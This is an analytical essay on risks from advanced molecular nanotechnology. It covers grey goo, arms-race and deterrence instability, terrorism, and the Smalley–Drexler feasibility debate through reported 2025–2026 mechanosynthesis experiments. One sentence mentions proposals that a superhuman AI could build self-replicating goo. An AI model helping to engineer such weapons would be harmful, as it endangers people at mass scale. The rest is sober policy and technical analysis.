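Grey goo was so frightening because it might happen by accident. *Engines of Creation* had warned, in a line that Freitas quotes, that this end to the human adventure "could stem from a simple laboratory accident". The people closest to the idea gave up that claim over about four years. In 2003, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* described grey goo as "now considered unlikely, but still possible". Chris Phoenix and Drexler explained the change the following year in "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", published in the journal *Nanotechnology*.

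Early proposals for making molecular machines in large numbers copied the only available example, the bacterium. They described a small machine that carries everything it needs to make another. Phoenix and Drexler argued that this is a poor way to run a factory. A nanofactory can build the parts of a second nanofactory, so production can still grow exponentially without any single small device in it having to copy itself. According to the extract in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, such a factory would never have to move, forage for materials or change gradually as living things do.

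The same book quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology on what a piece of grey goo would need, all of it in one tiny package:

- a means of moving through the environment;
- a thin shell that keeps out stray chemicals and ultraviolet light;
- a complete set of blueprints, with a computer to read them;
- a metabolism that breaks down whatever it meets into simple feedstock;
- fabricators that turn the feedstock into new machines.

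Of the parts a runaway replicator would need, the small devices inside a nanofactory have only the fabricators. They get instructions, power and purified chemicals from the rest of the plant, and they stop working if someone removes them. Each missing ability would take a great deal of engineering to add. A fault might make a nanofactory turn out defective products or catch fire, but it is very hard to see how a fault could give it the ability to digest living things.

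The Center concluded that molecular manufacturing posed "absolutely no risk of creating gray goo by accident at any point". That is a strong claim about a machine nobody has built. Freitas had allowed for one kind of accident, in which researchers trying to make artificial life in hardware end up with more than they intended, but they would have already chosen to build something free-living. The argument is convincing for ordinary manufacturing, and anyone can check it by comparing the two lists of parts.

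Trust matters a little here, because they had reasons to want grey goo forgotten. In 2000, Finney suspected that the Foresight Institute had made "a political decision to downplay gray goo". Drexler has openly said that he thinks the phrase did harm. In his Times Higher Education essay, he said he had described a worst case in 1986 because he feared the benefits would dazzle the public, and had not expected swarms of "nanobugs" to dominate discussion of the subject. Researchers in other kinds of nanotechnology then tried to distance themselves from grey goo by denying that molecular machines were possible.

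He still thought it would have been irresponsible to leave the dangers out, but he regretted the "appealingly alliterative" name. He suggested, surely correctly, that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less attention. He also wished he had started sooner with the image of a desktop factory, a bulky machine with a fan and small rubber feet that, like a printer, would be unlikely to move around by itself.

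Drexler went further in *No gooey nonsense* (2008), a comment on a journal article, where he called the scenarios "popular fantasies" that had grown out of "a few quite different statements" in his first book. That is hard to reconcile with the book, which described a laboratory accident setting off bacteria-like machines that turn the biosphere to dust. His claim that his own later designs made those passages obsolete is more defensible.

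None of this rules out someone building goo on purpose. Phoenix and Drexler accepted that a person could do it "with great difficulty and little incentive", but thought other kinds of weapons would be easier to make and more likely to attract funding. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology compared the likely culprits to people who release computer viruses for fun. But a virus writer can use computers that already exist, whereas the builder of a replicator would also have to invent the hardware. Some writers on AI have proposed a superhuman AI as a more capable builder.

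### A dry machine with wet food

Phoenix and Drexler explained why nobody needs a free-living replicator. Sceptics who focus on chemistry doubt that anyone could make one better than a bacterium, mostly because conditions in soil differ from those in a clean factory.

The reactions proposed for building diamond use carbon fragments that bond to almost anything they touch, including water, air and enzymes, so they need a very good vacuum. A sealed factory can have one, but a replicator feeding on leaves would have to keep bringing in wet, dirty, mixed material, turn it into a few pure chemicals and pass those into the vacuum. Some gas would leak in each time, and pumping it out takes energy. Small moving parts inside the vacuum also tend to stick together without water to separate them. If the machine digested leaves as cells do, with proteins in water, it would have to carry a more or less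 complete cell, and it is unclear what the diamond parts would then add.

Supporters reply that these objections often change one feature of the machine and hold the others fixed. Power could cross the vacuum wall as electricity or through a moving part, without any fuel molecules passing through. Researchers have simulated tools for placing carbon that look nothing like enzymes, so a flexible protein may not be the only way to control a reaction. Supporters also point to the confident nineteenth-century proofs that machines heavier than air could not fly. These answers are reasonable and work well for a nanofactory, but they are much weaker for a machine that has to consume whatever it lands on, because it must still take in impure material.

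Energy is a problem for the same reason. Diamond stores more chemical energy in a given volume than any other known material, so a diamondoid replicator has to build itself from food that contains less energy. Freitas estimated that a typical square metre of land carries about ten kilograms of living matter, each containing roughly 10 megajoules of usable energy. If a kilogram of replicators takes 100 megajoules to build, that is enough energy for one kilogram, although there is enough carbon for more than two. A bacterium growing on sugar with plenty of air is far more efficient and can turn about half the weight of its food into new cells. Freitas accepted that the replicators might never consume all the living matter, but added that any carbon released as carbon dioxide would still be lost to living things.

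Self-replicating machines would also have to compete with microbes, which have been fighting over the same food for more than three billion years. A sceptic will say that microbes would already be using any simple trick that helped. Diatoms, which are single-celled algae, build elaborate shells of silica, yet they still do their chemistry with soft proteins. Even after all that time, organisms face shortages, such as the lack of iron that limits plankton growth in parts of the open ocean. A machine that needed much more iron than plankton do would fare worse there.

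The best reply is that evolution works by small steps and has never produced whole classes of possible organisms. One such class is mirror life, hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules, which biologists have recently begun to worry about. A sceptic can answer that a mirror organism would be no more efficient than an ordinary one, only harder for immune systems to deal with. But that could be enough for it to spread, just as a weed doesn't have to grow faster than its neighbours if nothing eats it, and Drexler's artificial plants were inedible.

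Supporters also point out that life is a replicator that spread from small beginnings to cover the planet. However, that took hundreds of millions of years, and life is made of the soft, wet materials that the proposed machines were meant to improve on.

The premise about food is the weakest of the four. Whether anyone can build hard molecular machines at all is an open question, and Freitas's heat limit would slow goo but not stop it. But a nanofactory is fast because it has pure chemicals, a power cable and a cooling system, and a replicator living in a forest would have none of them. It would have to purify its own materials, generate its own power and shed its own heat inside a shell perhaps a thousandth of a millimetre across. If its designers made it work more like a bacterium instead, they would lose the main reason for expecting it to outcompete bacteria. In 2015 Open Philanthropy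 was still "highly uncertain" whether such machines were possible, and Freitas's calculation cannot settle the question because he assumed that somebody had already built one.

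## Could people use advanced nanotechnology to kill on a mass scale?

Most people who worry about advanced nanotechnology now worry about war, mainly because every army wants better weapons and grey goo would be of no use to anybody. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix said his greatest concern was that nanofactories would let people invent new weapons and then produce them at an exponential rate.

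Such weapons would be cheap to make in factories that run on common chemicals and copy themselves. In Phoenix's example, a factory copies itself every day. Designers could also change a weapon quickly, because the machine that made the prototype could make the final version from an edited file.

Rivals would find such weapons hard to count. Cold War arms control relied heavily on weapons being large, as Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who studies disarmament, explains in his lecture *New Military Technology, International Security and Preventive Arms Control* (2017). He shows that American satellites could photograph a missile base under construction in Russia in 1961 and 1962, and later an aircraft carrier in a Ukrainian shipyard. A nanofactory could switch from making medical equipment to making weapons within a day, and satellites would not detect the change. Even an exact count would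 be out of date within days if the factories worked at anything like the proposed speed.

Using nanotechnology to kill on a mass scale does not depend on an exotic way of killing. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a Foresight Institute conference, Gubrud (1997) dismissed most imaginary superweapons as irrelevant. He argued that "it is easy to kill" but hard to do so with impunity when the enemy is numerous and well armed, so he concentrated on how nanotechnology factories would affect the balance between armed states.

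### A head start measured in hours

Gubrud wrote that nobody was racing to build assemblers in 1997 because nobody was close to succeeding. He expected governments to begin once the machines looked about five years away. A crash programme would be expensive and would put a country at most a few years ahead, because others could catch up for less money.

He was more afraid of the race that would start once two or more rivals owned such machines, which he thought might copy themselves every fifteen minutes or so. Suppose that two countries' stocks of machinery both double every $T$, and that one country starts later by a delay $d$. While both keep doubling, the leader has

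$$2^{d/T}$$

times as much as the other. With a doubling time of fifteen minutes, a country that starts 45 minutes late has an eighth of its rival's machinery. With Drexler's 10,000 seconds, it would fall that far behind in a little over eight hours, and with Phoenix's daily doubling in three days. Gubrud thought that even an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack. A government that suspected a rival of starting could hardly afford to wait for proof.

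The advantage would also be temporary. The leader would eventually run short of energy or materials, and a rival with the same resources would then catch up in roughly the time it had originally been behind. This makes the situation more dangerous, because the leading government would have to use its advantage soon or lose it.

Gubrud borrowed two ideas from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if a sudden spurt gives one side a real advantage, and a crisis is unstable if there is a real advantage in striking first. He argued that machines that copy themselves would almost guarantee an unstable arms race. Crises would be most unstable at sea and in orbit, where the two sides' forces would mingle. As their numbers grew and the distances between them shrank, an attacker could hit everything at once before the victim's orders to respond arrived.

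Gubrud's timetable is hard to believe, though. He thought a complete build-up might take as little as a day. If a country's factories used no more energy per kilogram than aluminium smelting, making a million tonnes of weapons in one day, about the weight of ten large aircraft carriers, would take about 625 gigawatts. That is more than all the power stations in the United States produce on average. The country would have to build the power supply first, and other governments would see it. Gubrud accepted that early machines would be slower and need more energy. A race that took months would leave some time for diplomacy, but each side would still have a reason to start early.

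The political conditions matter as much as the doubling time. At least two hostile powers must be at a similar level and unable to trust each other's promises or inspect each other's factories. Gubrud didn't expect any country to get far enough ahead to disarm the rest. He thought nuclear weapons would long protect countries that fell behind, and he doubted that democratic politicians would attack a large power without provocation. But he thought the fear that a country might get that far ahead would still start the race.

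Phoenix took the possibility of a real lead more seriously. He thought a country might bomb a rival's laboratories and industry, or force very intrusive surveillance on it, to stop it developing advanced nanotechnology first. A government could get such a lead through a secret programme, which he thought might take only ten years and give no warning. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed disagreed about how plausible a secret programme was. They thought that without one, dangerous advances were extremely unlikely to surprise anyone watching the field closely.

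Trade might also stop deterring countries from war. *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an essay from the technology-ethics institute IEET, argues that countries able to make everything at home would have less reason to stay on good terms. Gubrud made the same point and added that countries would quarrel over parts of the oceans and space that had suddenly become worth exploiting. But the European powers traded heavily with each other before they went to war in 1914, so losing trade might matter less than these writers suppose.

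*Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) makes the best-developed case that an arms race is not inevitable. It points out that only ten of the world's 200 or so countries have ever built nuclear weapons, and that only two of those ran an open-ended race. It says that nothing comparable happened with chemical or biological weapons. This is a useful correction, but the comparison is shaky. Most countries have no civilian reason to own a bomb factory, whereas nearly all of them would want nanofactories for ordinary goods, and would then have most of what they needed for an arms build-up. The Soviet Union also ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned such programmes. And the open-ended nuclear race was dangerous even though only two countries took part.

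### Would nuclear deterrence still work?

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack and reach their targets. Gubrud described how advanced nanotechnology might weaken that belief. A country could dig shelters for its whole population in days and build interceptors in almost any number. Swarms of small sensors could find submarines that now hide in the open ocean, and tiny sabotage devices might enter a rival's territory long before a war. Even if these measures worked imperfectly, they could persuade a leader that a nuclear war was winnable.

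Half of that list is defensive. Defenders would have the same factories as attackers, and people often raise this as an objection to the whole argument. But defenses can also make war more likely. A shelter that saves millions of lives in a war also makes it easier to consider starting one, and a rival that sees it being built may attack before it is finished.

A threatened nuclear power, however, could respond by hiding its weapons better or making many more of them. By Gubrud's count, the world had manufactured about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945, and he thought the United States could build hundreds of thousands using only conventional technology. With molecular manufacturing, he could imagine arsenals in the millions. His conclusion that "deterrence will become obsolete" goes further than his argument supports. He had shown that deterrence might become more expensive, more frightening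 and less reliable, but he had also shown how a country that was falling behind could try to preserve it.

Phoenix's version requires less of the technology, because nobody has to build a perfect shield. Mutual assured destruction, the Cold War arrangement in which each side could destroy the other whoever struck first, works only if each side has a fair idea of what the other can do. If new kinds of attack and defence keep appearing, neither government can judge this with any confidence. The arrangement breaks down if weapons change faster than intelligence agencies can follow and the governments involved already expect the worst of each other.

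Trouble has arisen during this sort of change before. Thirteen years passed between the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the Cuban missile crisis, and Gubrud blamed much of the tension at the end of that period on the arrival of long-range missiles. Altmann puts the warning time at hours for bombers but only 10 to 35 minutes for ballistic missiles. The two sides eventually adjusted to missiles, but they had years to do it. Gubrud argues that a quick series of such changes would leave no time to adjust to any of them.

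Umbrello and Baum expect almost the opposite outcome. They argue that most states want precise weapons with small explosions and have little use for more weapons of mass destruction. If nanofactories made precise weapons cheap, Russia and the United States might be willing to give up their nuclear arsenals. That would remove the risk of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests around the world. They rate this benefit as comparable to solving climate change, though they admit that states would be more likely to use precise weapons than nuclear ones.

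This could happen after both sides had the new weapons and had got used to them. Before then, the weapons might well have the opposite effect. Russian officials have long cited American precision weapons and missile defences as reasons not to make deeper nuclear cuts, and a sudden improvement in both would strengthen their case.

### Small groups with the weapons of a state

Howard (2002), in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, begins with Bill Joy's warning of a "surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". Governments guard rare materials to keep such people from getting nuclear bombs, but a nanofactory would need none of those materials, so Bostrom's point about policing applies here. If someone had already designed a weapon, the design could be shared as a file.

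An attack by a group would require different conditions from a war. The factories have to be common, and the group has to be able to get one that will make weapons. It also needs a working design and has to escape police notice. Finally, a group that can do all this has to want to kill an enormous number of people.

Altmann doubts that terrorists could develop such weapons themselves, because they have little money, few scientists and nowhere to test anything, and the police are pursuing them. He thinks that states would develop the weapons, which would then spread through legal, semi-legal and black markets. If he is right, the danger from small groups depends largely on what states have already decided to build. But he also warns that several new technologies allow people to make things in small, inconspicuous places, using software they might download. A general-purpose nanofactory would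 be an extreme example, and would remove much of the protection that terrorists' lack of skill provides today.

Umbrello and Baum consider rogue states and terrorists a more serious worry than an arms race. They compare the problem to biotechnology and write that a world where small groups can cause global harm is fragile. But they also point out that few groups want global destruction, and that the same factories could make better sensors for finding hidden arsenals. They find the military effects hard to judge overall, but tentatively expect a net benefit. Phoenix also saw some hope in the fact that people have left many dangerous uses of biotechnology alone, and that petrol, which might have sounded terrifying in advance, never became a major threat as an incendiary. The petrol comparison is not very comforting, because a society can survive many petrol attacks but might not survive one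 successful attack of the kind Joy had in mind.

According to Open Philanthropy, Drexler's answer is that manufacturers could build nanofactories that make only a limited range of products, excluding weapons. This would probably stop most buyers who wanted to misuse one. It would not stop a government from building its own unrestricted factories, and anyone who obtained one of those could use it to make more unrestricted factories.

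The arms race is most dangerous when one or two states have the technology, while terrorism is most dangerous when everybody has it. Phoenix used to prefer development by governments, but by 2014 he thought a loose, public community of hobbyists and academics would be safer, because progress would be more gradual and no country would be likely to get a big lead. That is a sensible choice for someone who thinks a great war is the worst outcome, but it would give more people access to the tools.

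### Defenders, and the weapons that already exist

If attackers and defenders both have nanofactories, it is unclear which side would have the advantage. Phoenix thought nanofactories would be much easier to use for attack, because they could make large numbers of weapons in many sizes and types. An attacker also chooses the time and the method, and the defender has to recognise the attack before making anything to stop it. Nobody has published a calculation that shows which side would have the advantage, and a good one would require knowing what the weapons were.

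The objection is much stronger against terrorists than against rival states. A small group with one factory would face a world with millions of them, and the authorities could use that advantage to search for the group, protect people and replace whatever it destroyed. Two great powers would have no such difference in resources. The defender might still do well if some defensive technology worked against nearly everything. Open Philanthropy listed whether such a technology exists among the questions it had not answered.

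A simpler objection is that people can already kill on this scale. Nuclear-armed states have about 12,000 warheads, and Umbrello and Baum cite research finding that even a war using a fraction of the world's arsenal could cause widespread starvation. Defenders of the argument can accept this and still claim that nanofactories would let more people cause such a catastrophe and make governments more willing to strike first. How much that adds to the risk depends on how likely nuclear war is without nanofactories, and the people who fear nanotechnology have not generally tried to estimate the added risk.

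### What Open Philanthropy concluded in 2015

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) based its 2015 review mainly on conversations with five people: Drexler, Phoenix, the physicists Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty, and Adam Marblestone, an MIT researcher who was also one of the funder's scientific advisers.

The review gave most attention to weapons. It guessed that new types of drones, and uranium-enrichment centrifuges that were much easier to make, would be among the most worrying. It also listed mass production by terrorists and damage to deterrence as related risks. Drexler and Phoenix both thought grey goo was less likely than these dangers and would come later.

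Open Philanthropy called its review a shallow investigation. The review gave no probabilities and did not examine the technical case for APM in any depth. Drexler and Phoenix thought that a dangerous form of the technology might be possible within a decade, given a lot of money and agreement on how to proceed. The other three thought it was further away. Open Philanthropy concluded that APM did "not yet pose a significant risk".

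The review summarizes the argument fairly but adds little independent support for it. Two of the five interviewees had done more than almost anyone to develop the argument, and none was a specialist in military strategy. Nick Beckstead, who prepared the review, disclosed that he had worked with Drexler at Oxford and that the page relied heavily on Drexler's views. The only source for the terrorism risk and for the examples of drones and centrifuges is conversations without public notes, so readers can't find out who made these points or how confident they were.

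### Altmann's more conservative list

Altmann takes molecular nanotechnology seriously, but it is not his main subject. In the lecture abstract *Military Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control*, Altmann (2004) wrote that it would bring "much higher dangers" than other military nanotechnology, mainly through a race in automated weapons production and pressure to attack first. This is close to Gubrud's view, but the two men wrote a paper together in 2002, so it shouldn't count as an independent opinion.

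A year later, *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (Altmann, 2005) argued that the machines did not obviously break any law of nature and so deserved attention as a possibility. Altmann then set them aside and examined what armies might gain from nanotechnology without assemblers, mostly over the following twenty years. He expected radical advances in electronics, computers and materials, but only modest ones in explosives, heavy armour and nuclear weapons. He was most concerned about armed autonomous vehicles, very small robots, guns without metal parts, implants in soldiers' bodies, and new chemical and biological agents. He found no sign that defence against such weapons would have the advantage.

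The military was already funding this kind of nanotechnology. In 2003 the US Department of Defense received $243 million of the National Nanotechnology Initiative's $770 million budget. One of the centres it founded, the Institute for Soldier Nanotechnologies at MIT, set out to develop a battle suit that would monitor a soldier's body, help treat wounds and stop bullets.

Better armour and smaller sensors can help one side win a war, and Altmann argued that some of these weapons could make wars more likely. But ordinary factories make them at ordinary speeds, so they do not threaten human survival. The biological agents on his list are an exception because some germs can spread from person to person, but that danger would exist even if nobody ever built an assembler.

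## Can such machines be built, and how far has the work come?

In September 2001 the American chemist Richard Smalley published the best-known case against Drexler's machines, a two-page article in Scientific American called *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. Its subtitle gave his view of when such robots would arrive: "The simple answer is never". Smalley had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms, and was a leading advocate of national spending on nanotechnology. He had two objections, both of which he considered fundamental.

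Smalley called the first problem "fat fingers". When two molecules react, the atoms around the new bond all shift, and where each one settles depends on its neighbours. He concluded that an assembler would have to control all of these atoms at once, with an arm for each. The arms would also be made of atoms, so they would not fit in a space about a nanometre across.

His second objection was "sticky fingers". An arm has to bond to an atom to carry it, so when the arm pulls back, the atom may come away with it instead of staying on the workpiece.

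Drexler and several colleagues, including Freitas and Merkle, replied the same year. They said that many reactions need only two partners, so a builder could fix one to the workpiece and the other to a single tip. They accepted that some reactions would have a sticking problem, but saw no reason to think that all would. They added that neither problem could be fundamental, because the ribosome has neither.

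The argument ended in December 2003 with an exchange of letters in Chemical & Engineering News, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler complained that Smalley had misrepresented his proposal. He said he wanted to position whole reactive molecules and had never proposed gripping single atoms. The atoms in such molecules stay bonded to their neighbours during a reaction, so nothing else needs to hold them.

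Smalley then changed his argument. He agreed that enzymes and ribosomes can do precise chemistry, but said they work only in water and so cannot make anything that water would destroy. Biology, he said, "can't make a crystal of silicon, or steel, or copper". He argued that if Drexler's machine worked in water, it could make little beyond wood, flesh and bone. He asked Drexler to explain how a dry machine would work, since it would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

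Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. The machinery would keep the molecules apart until the right moment, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the conditions or choose a different product. Smalley agreed that a robot arm pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

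Smalley never showed that precise chemistry needs water. His own fullerenes form in hot carbon vapour, and manufacturers grow diamond and silicon crystals without any water. In a June 2004 letter reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote that no scientist had been willing to endorse this part of Smalley's case. But those dry methods deposit atoms all over a surface, so they don't answer Smalley's question of how anyone could add a fragment at one chosen place.

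Drexler never produced the list. The magazine printed a drawing of one proposed reaction, in which a tool carrying carbon moves in, twists and pulls away, but nobody had carried out the reaction. For everything else, he referred Smalley to the calculations in *Nanosystems* and said that with suitable molecules the steps could be as reliable as the switching in a computer. That claim depends mostly on finding suitable molecules. Smalley had also asked how the machine would notice damage and correct mistakes. Drexler replied that factories handle such problems with computers and spare capacity, which is a fair answer once the basic reactions work.

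Philip Moriarty, himself a sceptic, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* that Smalley "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis", though he credits Smalley with other important criticisms. He also accepted a modest version of the fat-fingers problem, pointing out in a discussion on Richard Jones's blog, Soft Machines, that even a tip with a radius of one nanometre would be too bulky for some of the reactions in *Nanosystems*.

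### Working against heat and sticky surfaces

Jones made a different argument, which I think has held up better than Smalley's. In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), he explained why pictures of tiny submarines in the bloodstream look absurd to a physicist. At that size, water resists motion mainly through its viscosity, so the submarine could not coast. Water molecules would constantly knock it about, its parts would bend, and it would probably stick to the first surface it touched.

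Cells make use of all this. Random motion carries molecules to where the cell needs them, sticky surfaces hold the right parts together, and proteins work by changing shape. Jones concluded that the way to build sophisticated machines at this scale is to use soft materials and copy biology. He did not think Drexler's hard machines broke any physical law, but he judged them the approach "least likely to deliver results".

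A defender can point out that Drexler's factories would be dry. Without water there is no viscosity and no bombardment by water molecules. Heat still makes solid parts vibrate, though. If an arm has stiffness $k_s$, its tip wanders in any one direction by a typical distance of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{k_B T}{k_s}},$$

where $T$ is the absolute temperature and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wanders by about 0.02 nanometres, well within the tenth of a nanometre that Drexler's scheme allows. An arm a hundred times floppier wanders by 0.2 nanometres and would often miss its target.

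Jones accepted this calculation from *Nanosystems* for the tip of a single arm. But in Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, he wrote that it does not show that a complicated machine would work. The supports and mountings would wobble too, and nobody had simulated a whole mechanism with all its parts vibrating.

His other five challenges were just as specific:

- Small pieces of diamond do not always keep the surface a designer draws. Some rearrange themselves and end up with a coating like graphite, which would ruin a gear.
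- Where researchers could compare the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with detailed simulations, the estimates were much too low. A factory packed with moving surfaces might overheat, and the heat would make the parts less stable.
- The book's electric motor exists only in outline, and it depends on gaps so exact that thermal wobble could spoil them.
- The factory must take in its raw materials while keeping out practically every molecule of water and oxygen. Pumps in living cells select molecules well, but they let some wrong ones through, and Jones suspects that they work only because they are flexible.
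- Nobody has explained how to get there from present technology. Jones could not see how Drexler's soft path would ever get from water to a vacuum.

Jones told his readers to think of the list as a referee's report on a $50 million proposal. He would reject the proposal but offer $2 million for preliminary studies, and ask the applicants to come back in two years.

Freitas and Merkle replied to a later article by Jones in June 2008. Their letter, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, called several of the items "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". The Nanofactory Collaboration had kept its own list of unsolved problems since 2001, and it added those that Jones and Moriarty raised. The two sides therefore largely agreed about what remained to be solved. They disagreed about how likely it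 was that anyone could solve all of these problems in a single machine, which cannot be determined from a list of them.

### Which materials would work?

At a public debate in Nottingham in 2005, Moriarty pointed out that nobody had ever done a mechanosynthesis experiment on diamond, even one as basic as pulling a single hydrogen atom off its surface. He asked how people could say there were no showstoppers without any experiments. He later won funding to try such experiments himself. According to IEEE Spectrum, the work on diamond went badly, while the work on silicon was more hopeful.

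His main doubt concerned materials. In his exchanges on Soft Machines, he argued that mechanosynthesis needs a surface with almost no stray unsatisfied bonds, atoms that stay where the tool puts them, and bonds that point in definite directions. Very few materials meet all three conditions. He expected that researchers would manage "a limited number of mechanosynthesis steps" on hydrogen-covered diamond or silicon, but he saw no reason to extend this to most of the periodic table, as some of Drexler's supporters did. A factory that works in one or two materials is far less alarming than one that can make almost anything, although Drexler's designs do get a great deal out of carbon alone.

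Moriarty and Jones also objected to the way supporters planned their factories. Chris Phoenix had designed a nanofactory from the top down and left the individual reactions for chemists to fill in later, much as a programmer can ignore what happens inside the processor. The two physicists replied that the available reactions determine which shapes, and therefore which machines, a builder can make. If the reactions differ from what the designer assumed, the plan for the factory may have to change.

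By 2014 Moriarty thought that APM was probably feasible in principle for a narrow set of materials. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), he preferred silicon to diamond because large, flat areas with few defects are easier to prepare in silicon. Nobody knew how to build larger objects, work fast, correct errors or even see properly what they were building. He guessed, optimistically, that in about 30 years researchers might use a microscope to build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom, by a method that could not be scaled up. He considered advanced APM extremely unlikely before then.

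### The official reviews of 2004 and 2006

Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported in 2004 that they had seen no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. The US National Research Council examined Drexler's proposals in its 2006 review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative. It identified no specific error in his calculations, but said that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such systems could perform, how fast, or with how many mistakes. It recommended funding experiments that could be tied to the theory.

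The British verdict sounds much harsher than the American one, but the two are compatible, because there were calculations and hardly any experiments. Both verdicts also partly reflect how little attention researchers had paid to the subject. Moriarty told GiveWell that few nanoscientists knew Drexler's work well, and that nobody had formally published a thorough criticism of it. A search of the literature would therefore find little evidence for the machines and few reported errors in the theory, whether or not the theory was right.

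### The experiments of 2025 and 2026

The experiments that the National Research Council had asked for eventually came from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company funded by the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government. Freitas and Merkle work with the company and have co-authored its main papers. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry*, a blog post by one of the company's researchers, says outsiders had heard so little because the small group working on diamondoid mechanosynthesis published its last academic paper in 2011 and then filed many patents. The company's first experimental paper on its molecular tools, published in August 2025, described molecules that attach themselves to silicon by several legs and hold a reactive group away from the surface.

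An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a flat surface, and its operators seldom know exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip. CBN reversed this arrangement. The moving part of its microscope ends in a small, flat, very clean patch of silicon, and tall molecules on the surface opposite serve as the tips. Because chemists designed these molecules, the operators know what they are made of. Each molecule can both image the silicon patch and react with it. The operators line one up with a chosen spot, bring the two sides together until a bond forms, pull them apart and take another image to see what has changed. Then they move to a fresh molecule for the next step. They do all this in a vacuum at very low temperatures.

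In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) used the method to pull single hydrogen atoms off silicon at about 4 degrees above absolute zero (4 K). They succeeded in 27 of 28 trials.

In May 2026, Cowie and colleagues went on to add material. They first removed pairs of hydrogen atoms electrically to create reactive sites on the silicon, then used the molecules to deliver a unit of two carbon atoms to each site. They placed nine units, or 18 carbon atoms, in an X. They also added a second unit on top of an existing one, making a chain of four carbon atoms that nobody had reported on silicon before. Building two such chains side by side took four steps. The two-carbon units stayed intact for days to weeks.

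A month later, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of the same tool on bare silicon, without the hydrogen covering, where it was much less predictable. It delivered its carbon in only about half of the attempts, and in many of the others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead. The researchers then redesigned the tool to always remove silicon, and it did so in all 163 attempts.

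| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom from silicon | about 4 K | 27 of 28 | 96% | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a two-carbon unit on a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 | 93% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second unit beside the first | 4 K | 71 of 73 | 97% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one of the two units to four carbons | 4 K | 45 of 49 | 92% | Cowie and colleagues |
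| Extend the other unit to four carbons | 4 K | 27 of 32 | 84% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a two-carbon unit on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 | 54% | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 | 100% | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 | 100% | Blue and colleagues |

The last row is encouraging because 77 K is the temperature of liquid nitrogen, which is much cheaper and easier to work with than the liquid helium needed for 4 K. A true failure rate of about 3% could still produce a hundred successes in a row, however. The fall from 97% to 84% in the middle of the table may mean that steps get harder as the site becomes more crowded. The same wrong product kept appearing in the last of those steps, and Cowie and colleagues suggest that the incoming carbon may have bonded to the neighbouring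 chain. But the 84% figure is based on only 32 attempts, so the true rate could be anywhere from 68% to 93%.

Because these images don't show bonds directly, the researchers identify a product by comparing its image with a simulated one, ruling out other structures and checking how the spent tool has changed. This is persuasive for the simple products, because the same images appeared repeatedly.

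All of these results come from a single company that hopes to sell the technology. Blue and colleagues declare this interest and their patents, and say that the company owns the underlying data, though academics may ask for them. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an outside article for supporters of cryonics, lists independent replication as an open question. Its readers have every reason to welcome the results, because they hope future medicine can revive people preserved at low temperature after death, and the repairs would need something like molecular machines. A second laboratory repeating the May experiment would add more confidence than another paper from the company.

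### How much of Smalley's case survives?

If the results hold up, Smalley was wrong to call his two problems fundamental. A single molecule on one side and a flat surface on the other were enough to control the reaction, without a separate finger for each atom. The carbon came off the tool and stayed on the silicon. The reaction took place in a vacuum, although Smalley had insisted that any such system would need a liquid. Biostasis concludes that fat and sticky fingers have turned out to be "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions", at least in these limited systems, and that seems right to me.

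The sticking problem was real, though. When the tool pulls back, the carbon's bond to either the tool or the silicon has to break. Cowie and colleagues used small model molecules to calculate the strengths of the two bonds. The bond to the tool was about 1% stronger, which would suggest that the carbon should usually stay on the tool, but in the experiment it usually went to the silicon. On bare silicon, with the same tool, the carbon transferred only about half the time. So the outcome depends on fine details of the site, and calculation alone did not predict it well. This is close to what the National Research Council had said in 2006.

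Blue and colleagues attribute the redesigned tool's behavior mainly to replacing a single germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon unit more tightly. They also shortened the tool's legs, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes. Either way, a chemist can design a tool to release its load or to keep it, as Drexler had argued.

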